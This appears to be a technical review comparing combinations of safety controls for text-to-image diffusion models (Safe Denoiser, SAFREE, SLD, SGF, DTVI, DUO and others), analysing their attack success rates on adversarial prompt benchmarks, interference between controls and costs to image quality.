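$$E_{\text{safe}} = E_{\text{data}} + \beta^{*}\,\big(E_{\text{data}} - E_{\text{unsafe}}\big), \qquad \beta^{*} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The paper writes $\beta^{*}$ as an equivalent ratio of probability densities. The correction points away from the average unsafe image, and it grows as the latent becomes more likely to produce an unsafe image. Suppose that for one number in the latent, the overall average is 0.5, the unsafe average is 0.9 and $\pi$ is 0.2. Then $\beta^{*}$ is 0.25 and the safe average is 0.4.

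Computing $\beta^{*}$ exactly is infeasible because it would require comparing the latent with the whole training set at every step. Kim and colleagues instead estimate the unsafe average from a set of reference images, giving most weight to those closest to the latent. They replace $\beta^{*}$ with the latent's average closeness to these images, multiplied by a constant $\eta$. The exact formula would guarantee safe images, but the approximation does not. For nudity, the reference set is 515 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from I2P prompts and that NudeNet gave a nudity probability above 0.6. When combined with another control, the correction switches off if the latent is far enough from the references. It also acts only in the first 22% of the noise schedule, or about 11 of 50 steps, because it spoils fine detail later on.

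To combine Safe Denoiser with SAFREE, the researchers put the safe average in place of the ordinary one in the guidance formula:

$$\hat{x}_0 = E_{\text{safe}} + \lambda\,\big[E_{\text{data}}(\tilde{c}) - E_{\text{data}}\big]$$

Here $\hat{x}_0$ is the predicted picture, $\lambda$ is the guidance scale and $\tilde{c}$ is the prompt's embedding after SAFREE has edited it. The two corrections add, so combining them avoids the loss that comes with averaging. Safe Denoiser can't change SAFREE's edit of the embedding, which depends only on the prompt, but SAFREE can affect Safe Denoiser because it changes the latent and therefore the latent's distance from the reference images.

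A small demonstration shows why reference images might catch content that text-based controls miss. Given the prompt "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings", Stable Diffusion 1.4 imitated Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. The prompt names neither the painter nor the painting, so a text-based control has nothing to remove. With four versions of *The Scream* as references, Safe Denoiser removed the style and kept Barbie, both with and without SAFREE.

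### Four rates for two stacks

Kim and colleagues ran 1,000 nudity prompts from MMA-Diffusion with SAFREE, with Safe Denoiser, with both and with neither. They also report results for SLD with and without Safe Denoiser on the same prompts, so the same four-way comparison can be made for SLD and Safe Denoiser. An attack counts as successful if NudeNet gives the image a nudity probability above 0.6.

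| Safe Denoiser combined with | Neither | Other control alone | Safe Denoiser alone | Both | Independence benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 96.2% | 60.1% | 63.3% | 46.9% | 39.5% |
| SLD | 96.2% | 88.1% | 63.3% | 48.1% | 58.0% |

Both stacks are complementary, but adding Safe Denoiser to SAFREE removes fewer harmful images than the independence benchmark predicts, while adding SLD to Safe Denoiser removes more. Safe Denoiser removes 34% of the harmful images on its own, but only 22% of those that remain after SAFREE. In Bliss's formula this corresponds to a correlation $r$ of 0.36, so the two controls seem to fail on many of the same prompts. SLD removes only 8% of the harmful images on its own, but 24% of those that remain after Safe Denoiser.

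The apparent synergy in the second result may simply be an effect of NudeNet's threshold. SLD may reduce the nudity in many images but leave them above the threshold. These images count as failures of SLD, even though a further reduction may be enough to bring them below it.

Differences in settings also complicate the comparison. Kim and colleagues used an $\eta$ of 0.33 with SAFREE and 0.03 with SLD, and they changed how quickly a reference image loses influence with distance. The benchmark is valid only if Safe Denoiser has the same settings alone as in the stack, which can be true of at most one of these two stacks. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gaps to the benchmarks, which are 7 and 10 points, because with 1,000 prompts the standard error of each stack's rate is about 1.6 points.

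When Safe Denoiser was combined with SAFREE, the attack success rate was lowest at intermediate values of the threshold below which Safe Denoiser switches off. Correcting every latent let more attacks succeed than correcting only those close to the reference images. This fits the concern about overshoot, although the test doesn't show what went wrong in the additional failures.

### Harms other than nudity

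The same paper tests seven kinds of harm on 10,000 prompts from CoPro, a large collection of safe and unsafe prompts, with 3,000 I2P images as references. The scores below are Q16's estimates, in percent, of how likely an image is to be inappropriate.

| Category | Neither | Safe Denoiser | SLD | SLD + Safe Denoiser | SAFREE | SAFREE + Safe Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 26.9 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 15.6 |
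| Hate | 15.4 | 14.8 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Illegal activity | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.1 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| Self-harm | 31.9 | 20.9 | 24.7 | 16.9 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| Sexual | 12.0 | 10.9 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| Shocking | 22.1 | 20.9 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 27.4 | 23.0 | 21.7 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 18.5 |
| Average | 22.3 | 18.7 | 17.0 | 15.1 | 15.3 | 14.4 |

On average, each stack scores lower than either of its controls alone. Neither reaches its independence benchmark, which is 14.3 for the stack with SLD and 12.8 for the stack with SAFREE.

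Four cases meet the definition of destructive interference, although the averages don't show them. They are the hate and shocking content categories with SLD, and the illegal activity and shocking content categories with SAFREE. The largest increase is 1.7 points. Each category has about 1,400 prompts, so the standard error is close to one point and none of the four cases is convincing by itself.

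But all four occur in categories where Safe Denoiser alone lowers the score by about a point or less. When combined with another control, it helps most against self-harm content, where it also helps most alone. This fits the geometry of adding corrections, where a second control helps only as far as it reduces the harm on its own. On these figures, someone who mainly wanted to prevent pictures of illegal activity would have no reason to add Safe Denoiser to SAFREE.

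### When the weaker control makes the better stack

*Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) presents a successor to Safe Denoiser, which two of the three researchers also worked on. Like Safe Denoiser, Safety-Guided Flow (SGF) pushes the latent away from reference images, but it calculates the push from a statistical distance between the latent and the reference set, and adjusts it to how far away the images are. The researchers tested SGF with the same prompts and 515 reference images as Safe Denoiser. The next table gives attack success rates for three prompt collections, with their sizes in brackets, and image quality on harmless captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

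| Controls | Ring-A-Bell (79) | UnlearnDiff (116) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| SLD + Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.6 | 29.1 |
| SLD + SGF | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.8 | 28.1 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.6 | 30.7 |
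| SAFREE + SGF | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.7 | 30.4 |

Adding SGF lowers every attack success rate. On Ring-A-Bell, the rate drops from 48.1% to 22.8% when SGF is added to SLD, and from 27.8% to 5.1% when it is added to SAFREE. Ring-A-Bell has only 79 prompts, so the second drop is from 22 images to 4.

The apparent benefit of adding Safe Denoiser to SAFREE depends heavily on the baseline. Yoon and colleagues measured 11% for SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell in their own paper. Compared with that figure, the 12.7% for SAFREE with Safe Denoiser would look no better than SAFREE alone.

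On MMA-Diffusion, adding SGF reverses the safety ranking of the two older controls. SAFREE alone is much safer than SLD alone, with harmful-image rates of 60.1% and 88.1%, but SLD with SGF is safer than SAFREE with SGF, at 29.7% against 42.3%. A stack's safety depends on how many of the first control's failures the second can fix. SGF removes 66% of the harmful images that SLD lets through, but only 30% of those that SAFREE lets through. On Ring-A-Bell these figures are 53% and 82%, and the ranking doesn't reverse, so the MMA-Diffusion result doesn't show that SLD is generally the better partner for SGF.

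In the Safe Denoiser paper, Kim and colleagues attribute SLD's poor performance on MMA-Diffusion to how the prompts were made. The attackers had full access to the model and built prompts that don't explicitly mention nudity, so a text-based control has little to act on. If so, adding an image-based control such as Safe Denoiser should help most on these prompts. It does with SLD, removing 45% of the remaining harm on MMA-Diffusion and 26% on Ring-A-Bell. With SAFREE, however, it removes 22% on MMA-Diffusion and 54% on Ring-A-Bell. SAFREE is also text-based and also does worst on MMA-Diffusion, so the explanation is incomplete.

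The SGF paper gives no rate for SGF alone on these prompts. Synergy therefore cannot be computed, and we can't even tell whether the stacks are complementary, since SGF alone might do as well as either of them. Still, the two MMA-Diffusion results limit the possibilities, provided that SGF ran at the same settings in both stacks:

- If SGF alone has a rate below 42.3%, adding SAFREE makes it worse, which is destructive interference.
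- If SGF alone has a rate of 42.3% or more, the independence benchmark for SLD and SGF is at least 38.7%, and their measured 29.7% is better than that.

The second possibility seems more likely, because Safe Denoiser, a closely related method, has a rate of 63.3% on its own and also beats the benchmark when combined with SLD.

Timing could explain why SAFREE and SLD differ as partners for SGF. SAFREE acts only in the early steps, as SGF is also meant to, whereas SLD keeps correcting until the end and might remove what SGF has left. Alternatively, SAFREE may move the latent away from the reference images without removing all of the nudity, so that SGF's push weakens too soon. Measuring the strength of that push on the same prompts with and without SAFREE would test the second explanation.

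*Decoupled Safety Control*, an October 2026 paper that proposes a competing method, lists results for SLD and SAFREE with and without SGF. All four results match the SGF paper in every column, so they don't count as an independent replication. The paper adds confidence intervals on MMA-Diffusion of 26.9 to 32.6% for SLD with SGF and 39.2 to 45.4% for SAFREE with SGF. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the two combinations is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts.

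The same paper also checks whether the gap depends on NudeNet. Q16 flags 31% of the images from SLD with SGF and 44% of those from the SAFREE stack. Of two newer safety classifiers, ShieldGemma 2 flags 43% and 51% respectively, and Llama Guard 4 flags 40% and 49%. Five doctoral students who didn't know which method had produced each image judged 44% and 48% unsafe. All five comparisons, including NudeNet's, favour SLD with SGF, but the four-point gap in the students' ratings could be due to chance.

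People judged more images unsafe than NudeNet did, by 14 percentage points for the SLD stack and 6 for the SAFREE stack. Part of the SLD stack's advantage may therefore come from NudeNet missing nudity that people can see. Without human ratings of images from SLD alone and SAFREE alone on these prompts, we can't tell whether people would see a reversal.

### Editing the text and the attention layers

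Adding SGF to SAFREE combines controls from different papers. *DTVI* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2026) introduces two controls designed to work together and tests each one alone on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The first control edits the text embedding. It changes the whole sequence, whereas SAFREE changes only flagged tokens, because the text encoder spreads a word's meaning over the other tokens. Tan and colleagues train linear classifiers to find an unsafe direction for each of seven harms and remove the embedding's component along each direction. They then shift the embedding along the average difference between safe and unsafe prompts. They cap the total change at 10% of the embedding's length.

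The second control acts in the cross-attention layers at every denoising step. For each layer and step, the researchers first compute a vector $v$ of length 1 that points from the average features of safe prompts to those of unsafe ones. With features $h$ and a single kind of harm, the control computes

$$\tilde{h} = h - \max\big(0,\; 2\,\langle h, v\rangle\big)\,v$$

Because of the factor of 2, the control reverses the sign of a positive unsafe component rather than just removing it, so a $\langle h, v\rangle$ of 0.3 becomes −0.3. If the component is already zero or negative, the control does nothing. This avoids one of SLD's problems, because the second control doesn't alter features that the text edit has already cleaned.

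Tan and colleagues define their "defense success rate" as the reduction in unsafe images relative to the undefended model. The table instead shows the unsafe images that remain, as a percentage of the number generated with no control. P4D is another collection of prompts optimised to get past safeguards.

| Prompts | Text edit alone | Attention change alone | Both | Independence benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
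| I2P, sexual | 20.0% | 26.0% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 44.4% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| P4D | 73.0% | 31.3% | 13.3% | 22.8% |

The stack is complementary on all three sets and does at least about as well as independence predicts, but each set contains only 150 to 200 prompts. The percentages for MMA-Diffusion fit a baseline of 160 unsafe images, which would mean the stack left 4 where independence predicts 7. The gap is large enough to be interesting only on P4D, where it is roughly ten images. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judged the images, so these rates aren't comparable with those from NudeNet.

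The experiment also does not test each control alone at a higher strength. In the full stack, loosening the cap on the text edit increased the reduction in harm from 68% to 93% over the range tested, while FID rose from 15.4 to 27.7. A stronger text edit might therefore have achieved part of the gain without a second control.

A single control can also outperform the full DTVI stack on some measures. SafeRedir, which redirects a prompt's embedding only when it classifies the prompt as unsafe, left 7% of the harm on P4D, about half as much as DTVI. DTVI did better on average across four collections of sexual prompts, leaving 5.6% compared with SafeRedir's 10.9%. But SafeRedir changed harmless images far less, with an FID of 4.4 compared with 20.5 for DTVI.

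### A second control that can leave the picture alone

In the stacks described so far, nothing checks whether the second correction has improved the picture. Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, build such a check into their control. Late in the generation, usually after 70 to 80% of the steps, GuardPaint decodes the latent into a preview. A classifier that they call the auditor looks for nudity and violence and marks the affected area. If it finds any, a separate inpainting model produces five possible repairs of that area, and the auditor gives each repair $i$ a score:

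$$u_i = \max(0,\; S_i - S_0 - 0.01)\cdot \mathbf{1}[P_i \ge \tau_P]\cdot \mathbf{1}[F_i \ge \tau_F]\cdot B_i$$

$S_i$ is the safety of the repaired picture and $S_0$ that of the unrepaired one. The two middle terms are 1 if visual quality $P_i$ and faithfulness to the prompt $F_i$ reach their thresholds, and 0 otherwise. $B_i$ is the auditor's confidence that the repair suppresses the harm. GuardPaint inserts the highest-scoring repair back into the latent. If every score is zero, it leaves the latent unchanged.

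The same rule would be useful when GuardPaint runs after another control. $S_0$ would then be the safety of the earlier control's output, and GuardPaint would accept only repairs that made that output safer. This would rule out destructive interference, as measured by the auditor. But the auditor recognised only 78% of the held-out images that showed nudity, and an image it wrongly classifies as safe gets no repair. It could also be less accurate on pictures that an earlier control has distorted.

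Dhoot and colleagues tested GuardPaint on four generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the newer FLUX.1-dev, and reported the change in attack success relative to the undefended model. Those figures measure GuardPaint's effect on a generator with no other safeguard, so one can't use them to predict what it would add to SLD or SAFREE.

### What the second control costs

The combinations that include SAFREE do not seem to worsen FID. SAFREE with Safe Denoiser has a better FID than the undefended model, 22.6 against 25.0. Kim and colleagues measured the distance from real photographs, so a control can improve the score by making the pictures more varied. They suggest that Safe Denoiser does this by restoring some of the variety that strong text guidance removes, but warn that small improvements in FID may not be visible.

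Adding SGF lowers the CLIP score in every case, by 0.6 points with SAFREE and by 1.2 with SLD. SLD with SGF was the safest combination on MMA-Diffusion, but it produces worse images for harmless requests, with the lowest CLIP score and the highest FID in the comparison.

For DTVI, Tan and colleagues measured FID against the undefended model's own images. FID was 19.3 with the text edit alone, 12.7 with the attention change alone and 20.5 with both together. The two effects therefore don't simply add up. Adding the attention change to the text edit raises FID by only 1.2, but adding the text edit to the attention change raises it by 7.8.

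Adding a second control to SAFREE takes little extra computing time. In Kim and colleagues' tests, SAFREE alone increases the time per image from 3.18 to 4.22 seconds. With 515 reference images, the time is 4.24 seconds when SAFREE is combined with Safe Denoiser and 4.32 seconds when it is combined with SGF. With about 3,000 reference images, these times rise to 4.29 and 4.70 seconds.

Image-quality scores can fail to reveal a serious loss. In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues used Safe Denoiser alone on a generator that draws any of the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet, with photographs of Chihuahuas as references. The generator stopped producing recognisable Chihuahuas, and the usual measures of image quality fell only moderately, from 0.72 to 0.62 for realism and from 0.63 to 0.58 for variety. But for the other 999 classes, the share of images that a classifier recognised as the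 requested object fell from 76% to 14%.

Safe Denoiser acted for much longer in this experiment than in the nudity tests, so the same loss may not occur in those tests. The CLIP score would probably also reveal a failure this large, but it is less suited to finding smaller errors because a single similarity score for the whole picture can stay high when the right objects appear in the wrong number, colours or positions. A stack with a good CLIP score may therefore still have lost some of the generator's ability to follow detailed prompts.

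## Experiments that add guidance to a retrained model

In the stacks described so far, both controls steer a generator that has not been retrained for safety. Developers can also add SLD or SAFREE to an unlearned model. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) introduced DUO, a retraining method, in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, and described retraining and guidance as independent measures that developers can combine. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested this combination in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* and found that guidance often adds little to DUO and sometimes makes it less safe.

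### How DUO retrains the generator

Many unlearning methods train the generator to respond to a word such as "nudity" as it would to an empty prompt, and an attacker can get around this with a synonym or an invented word. DUO trains on images instead. Park and colleagues generate an unsafe image with Stable Diffusion 1.4, add noise to it, and denoise it again with guidance away from "naked" and toward "dressed", which gives a safe image with much the same composition. Training then makes the safe image more likely and the unsafe one less likely, and the network learns from the difference between them which features to remove.

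A parameter $\beta$ limits how far the retrained model may move from the original. In the ideal solution, the probability of an image $x$ becomes

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x)\; e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ measures how strongly the training pairs favour $x$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $r$ is 500 lower for an unsafe image than for its safe counterpart. At $\beta=250$ the odds of the unsafe image fall by a factor of 7.4, and at $\beta=2000$ by a factor of only 1.3. A low $\beta$ therefore means strong retraining.

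Violence was too varied for a single round of retraining, so Park and colleagues retrained the model separately for blood, suffering, guns and horror, then merged the results. For nudity, they recommend $\beta=500$ against attackers who can only write prompts and $\beta=250$ against attackers who have the model's weights.

These values don't carry over to other generators. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) applies DUO to a faster generator to remove one celebrity's likeness. The likeness score is 79.7 without retraining, 28.1 at $\beta=250$, and 78.1 at $\beta=1000$, where DUO has almost no effect.

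### Guidance on four strengths of DUO

Shin and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DUO at four values of $\beta$ and tested each model alone, with SLD-Medium, and with SAFREE. For nudity, they used 95 adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell and classified the images with NudeNet. For violence, they used 150 I2P prompts that very often lead to inappropriate images and classified the results with Q16. The table gives defense success rates.

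| Harm | $\beta$ | DUO alone | DUO + SLD | DUO + SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 250 (strongest) | 60.7% | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| Violence | 500 | 75.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| Violence | 1000 | 61.3% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| Violence | 2000 (weakest) | 18.7% | 58.0% | 57.3% |
| Nudity | 250 (strongest) | 89.5% | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| Nudity | 500 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 84.2% |
| Nudity | 1000 | 71.6% | 71.6% | 68.4% |
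| Nudity | 2000 (weakest) | 44.2% | 48.4% | 56.8% |

(For DUO alone on nudity at $\beta=250$ the paper prints 0.8974, which 95 prompts can't produce. The table assumes 85 safe images, or 0.8947.)

Adding a control lowers the defense success rate in four of the sixteen comparisons, leaves it unchanged in one and raises it in eleven. All four losses meet the definition of destructive interference, since a stack that does worse than DUO alone also does worse than the better of its two controls. The largest loss is on nudity at $\beta=500$, where adding SAFREE reduces the number of safe images from 88 to 80. This loss matters most in practice because Park and colleagues recommend that setting for defending against this kind of attack.

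The gap could still be due to chance. If the two runs were independent samples, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. But both runs used the same prompts, so the right test depends on how many prompts changed from safe to unsafe and how many changed from unsafe to safe, which Shin and colleagues don't report. If SAFREE made eight safe images unsafe and no unsafe images safe, the probability is below 1%. If it made safe all seven images that DUO had left unsafe, but made fifteen others unsafe, the probability is about 13%. With sixteen comparisons, one result of this kind is not surprising.

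The losses on violence at $\beta=250$ are weaker evidence. The number of safe images falls from 91 of 150 to 84 with SLD and 81 with SAFREE. Under the same independence assumption, gaps at least this large would arise by chance about 40% and 25% of the time, respectively. The gains at weak retraining are much clearer. At $\beta=2000$, the number of safe images rises from 28 to 87 with SLD and 86 with SAFREE.

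### Why the strength of retraining matters

Shin and colleagues call guidance "ineffective" for unlearned models in their title, but for violence this holds only when the retraining is strong. The pattern is partly trivial, because a weakly retrained model still produces more harmful images for a second control to remove.

Two of the violence models allow a fairer comparison because DUO alone makes them almost equally safe, with 91 safe images at $\beta=250$ and 92 at $\beta=1000$. This leaves a second control about the same room for improvement in both. Adding SLD lowers the number of safe images by 7 at $\beta=250$ but raises it by 22 at $\beta=1000$, while adding SAFREE lowers it by 10 and raises it by 27, respectively. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Something about strong retraining, beyond the safety it has already achieved, seems to make guidance less useful.

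One possible explanation is that retraining damages the images. Shin and colleagues measure how similar each image is to the original model's version, where 1 means identical. For DUO alone on violence, similarity falls from 0.82 at $\beta=1000$ to 0.32 at $\beta=250$. Q16 may flag some heavily altered images because they look disturbing, and guidance away from violence can't repair those. This could also explain why DUO is less safe at $\beta=250$ than at $\beta=500$, even though the lower value means stronger retraining and should make it safer. Park and colleagues found a similar decline in quality on harmless captions after retraining against violence, with FID rising from 13.4 at $\beta=1000$ to 18.3 at $\beta=500$.

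The nudity results don't show the same dependence on $\beta$. Both controls help slightly at the strongest setting, and SLD adds only four safe images at the weakest. The results may differ because only the nudity prompts are adversarial. In *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), SLD removes only 4% of the nudity that Ring-A-Bell prompts produce on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. SLD can't be expected to add much to DUO on prompts where it does so little by itself.

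Shin and colleagues give no rates for SLD or SAFREE without DUO, so the gains from adding them to DUO don't show that a stack is complementary. At $\beta=2000$ DUO changes the model so little that SLD might do just as well without it. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance*, a related paper discussed below, allows a rough estimate for SAFREE. On what appear to be the same 95 nudity prompts, 92% of images are harmful with no control and 64% with SAFREE alone. (The rate for SAFREE is much higher than in earlier tests because this version of Ring-A-Bell contains harder prompts.) At $\beta=2000$ the harmful rate is 56% with DUO alone and 43% with the stack, so the stack is complementary, though it falls short of the independence benchmark of 39%. At $\beta=1000$ the rate is 28% with DUO alone and 32% with the stack, against a benchmark of 20%. Adding SAFREE therefore helps at $\beta=2000$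 but is useless or slightly counterproductive at $\beta=1000$.

### Does the retrained model ignore the negative prompts?

Shin and colleagues explain the conflict by proposing that a retrained model no longer reacts to the written phrases that SLD and SAFREE rely on, such as "Sexual Acts" or "bleeding". They infer this from the safety results and do not measure the model's reaction to the phrases directly.

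The explanation can account for SLD having no effect, but not for SLD making the stack less safe than DUO alone. If the retrained network predicts the same noise with and without the list of harms, the difference $\epsilon(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon(z_t)$ is zero, SLD does nothing, and the stack should be exactly as safe as DUO alone. For the stack to be less safe, the list would still have to produce a correction, but in an unhelpful direction.

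SAFREE is harder to fit in. It computes its edit of the prompt from the text encoder's output, and DUO doesn't change the text encoder, so SAFREE makes the same edit to a given prompt's embedding on the original model and on every version of DUO. Retraining can only change how the network uses the edited embedding, or how SAFREE's second component rescales the latent features.

DUO is also an odd case for this explanation because Park and colleagues designed it not to depend on words. They don't modify the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. The network's reaction to unsafe words can still change, because the retrained layers process the output of cross-attention. Someone could check whether it does by running the original and retrained networks on the same latents and comparing the length and direction of $\epsilon(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon(z_t)$.

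### Learned embeddings in place of written phrases

As a fix, Shin and colleagues propose replacing the written negative prompts in SLD and SAFREE with an embedding learned from example images of the harm. The controls are otherwise unchanged, but they now steer generation away from something the retrained model still represents.

The repair raises the defense success rate in all eight combinations of harm and $\beta$ for both controls. On nudity at $\beta=1000$, the rate for DUO with SLD rises from 71.6% to 98.9% (from 68 to 94 safe images out of 95). The repaired stacks improve least over DUO alone on violence at $\beta=250$, where DUO alone reaches 60.7%, the repaired stack with SLD 62.0%, and the one with SAFREE 74.0%.

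All of these gains come with lower similarity to the original image. In the nudity example, similarity falls from 0.744 to 0.630. Some of this loss is intended, because the original image is often harmful and removing nudity necessarily changes it. Shin and colleagues report no quality scores for harmless prompts, so the effect on ordinary users is unknown.

A developer could also make DUO stronger or weaker instead of repairing the guidance. It is therefore useful to compare stacks with DUO alone at a similar level of safety or similarity:

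| Harm | Controls | $\beta$ | Defense success rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | DUO alone | 500 | 75.3% | 0.632 |
| Violence | DUO + SLD, written phrases | 1000 | 76.0% | 0.784 |
| Violence | DUO + SLD, learned embedding | 1000 | 88.0% | 0.693 |
| Nudity | DUO alone | 500 | 92.6% | 0.696 |
| Nudity | DUO + SLD, written phrases | 1000 | 71.6% | 0.744 |
| Nudity | DUO + SLD, learned embedding | 1000 | 98.9% | 0.630 |
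| Nudity | DUO + SLD, learned embedding | 2000 | 93.7% | 0.712 |

On violence, moderate retraining with ordinary SLD is as safe as the best version of DUO alone and changes the images much less, so adding the supposedly ineffective guidance is the better choice even without the repair. On nudity, weak retraining with the learned embedding gives almost the same results as DUO alone at $\beta=500$. The combination gets clearly safer than that only by changing the images more.

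The repair could have worked even if retraining had not removed the signal, because a learned embedding may describe the harm better than a list of phrases does on any model. In *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) used embeddings learned from human-rated images in existing controls, and report less objectionable content on generators that had not previously been retrained. In Shin and colleagues' results on nudity, the repair raises the number of safe images with SLD from 46 to 89 even at $\beta=2000$, the weakest retraining, which should have left the most signal intact and therefore little to restore. Running SLD with the learned embedding on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 would help to separate the two explanations.

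The repair also requires a set of harmful images and, in principle, a new embedding for each retrained model. Shin and colleagues found that a single embedding may be enough, because one learned for DUO at $\beta=500$ worked almost as well on the other versions. For SLD on nudity at $\beta=2000$, it had a defense success rate of 90.5%, compared with 93.7% for an embedding learned for that version.

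### Other controls on retrained models

*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), which also comes from the Korean university KAIST, tests a control that doesn't depend on the generator's reaction to unsafe words. During most of the denoising steps, the control estimates the finished picture and gives it to an outside scorer. It then shifts the prompt's embedding $c$ in the direction that raises the safety score $g$:

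$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g$$

where $\rho$ sets the size of the shift. For violence, the score is the negative similarity, according to CLIP, between the picture and the words "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror". SLD and SAFREE received the same words in this test. The difference is that they depend on the retrained generator or its text encoder to interpret the words, whereas the new control compares them with the picture itself.

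On several versions of DUO, the new control protects against violence better than SLD-Medium and SAFREE. This is consistent with retraining weakening the generator's response to unsafe words. But the new control also does better than both on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it may just be the stronger method. At full numerical precision, it uses more than three times as much memory as SLD.

*Safe Text-to-Image Generation* tests retraining methods other than DUO. Its control, Embedding Sanitizer, is a small network that edits the prompt's embedding before it reaches the image model. The researchers combined it with three retrained versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD trains the image network to respond to an unsafe concept as it would to an empty prompt. Safe-CLIP retrains the text encoder. SafeGen retrains the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another and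 don't take the prompt as input. The paper reports how much detected nudity each control removes on three collections of adversarial prompts. The table instead shows how much remains, as a percentage of the amount with no control.

| Retrained model | Prompts | Sanitizer alone | Retrained model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | SneakyPrompt | 9.1% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| ESD | Ring-A-Bell | 0.9% | 68.1% | 0.6% |
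| ESD | MMA-Diffusion | 14.8% | 24.0% | 1.4% |
| Safe-CLIP | SneakyPrompt | 9.1% | 61.6% | 14.8% |
| Safe-CLIP | Ring-A-Bell | 0.9% | 57.1% | 1.6% |
| Safe-CLIP | MMA-Diffusion | 14.8% | 20.1% | 9.7% |
| SafeGen | SneakyPrompt | 9.1% | 55.8% | 13.6% |
| SafeGen | Ring-A-Bell | 0.9% | 18.8% | 1.4% |
| SafeGen | MMA-Diffusion | 14.8% | 5.5% | 6.2% |

The Sanitizer complements ESD on all three collections, which supports the paper's conclusion from these results that the Sanitizer works well with other safeguards. But five of the six stacks that combine it with Safe-CLIP or SafeGen leave more nudity than the better of their two controls alone.

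A plausible reason for the Safe-CLIP result is that the Sanitizer learned to edit the output of the original text encoder, and Safe-CLIP gives it different embeddings. A developer can spot this dependency in advance, and retraining the Sanitizer on the new encoder might remove it.

More surprisingly, adding SafeGen to the Sanitizer raises the number of detected instances of nudity on SneakyPrompt from about 53 to 79. *SafeGen* (2024) argues that its retraining should complement text-based controls such as SLD because it does not change the path from the prompt to the picture. The Sanitizer acts only on that path, so by this argument the two should not interfere with each other. One image can contain several instances, so the evidence is weaker than the counts suggest, but the combination also does slightly worse than the better of the two controls alone on the other two collections.

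## Measurements of conflict between safety directions

SLD joins its list of about twenty harms into one text, for which the network makes a single noise prediction. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding more harms to such a list makes a control safer. On prompts for sexual images, SLD left 3.2% of the images harmful when its list named only sexual content, and 48.8% when it named all the harms.

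Xiang and colleagues also measured how the directions for different harms relate to each other, which can't be inferred from the harmful rates of a stack. They analysed SLD and SAFREE separately and never ran them together, so they compared directions only within each control. Their results therefore apply to a single control that has to handle several harms, not to a stack of two controls.

### Comparing the directions

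Xiang and colleagues divide SLD's list into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. At each denoising step, they compute a direction for each category from the difference between the noise prediction for its keywords and the prediction for the prompt. They define *harmful conflict* as occurring when the directions of several categories, applied together, overlap only partly, oppose each other or cancel. Almost any two categories conflict by this definition, because only parallel directions overlap completely.

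To plot the seven directions, the researchers reduce them to three dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most. In the plots, some arrows lie close together and others point in opposite directions, and the pattern changes from step to step. But principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average of all the vectors. The resulting vectors sum to zero, so some have to point against others even if the original directions were nearly parallel. Unless the researchers skipped this subtraction, the plots are not evidence that any two harms oppose each other.

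Their second measurement, the *retention ratio*, avoids this problem. It is the signed share of the pooled direction $g$ that lies along the direction $g_k$ of one category:

$$R_k = \frac{\langle g, g_k\rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g_k\|}$$

The paper defines the ratio in three steps, which reduce to the cosine of the angle between the pooled direction and the category's own direction. A ratio of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are perpendicular, and a negative ratio means the pooled direction points partly opposite to the category's.

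Suppose that in two dimensions the direction away from sexual content is $(1, 0)$ and the direction away from hate is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and they are 127° apart. If pooling averaged them, the result would be $(0.2, 0.4)$, with a length of 0.45 and a retention ratio of 0.45 for each category. If the hate direction were twice as long, $(-1.2, 1.6)$, the average would be $(-0.1, 0.8)$, and the ratio would be 0.87 for hate and −0.12 for sexual content. A control that used this average would push slightly towards sexual content, even though sexual content is on its list of harms.

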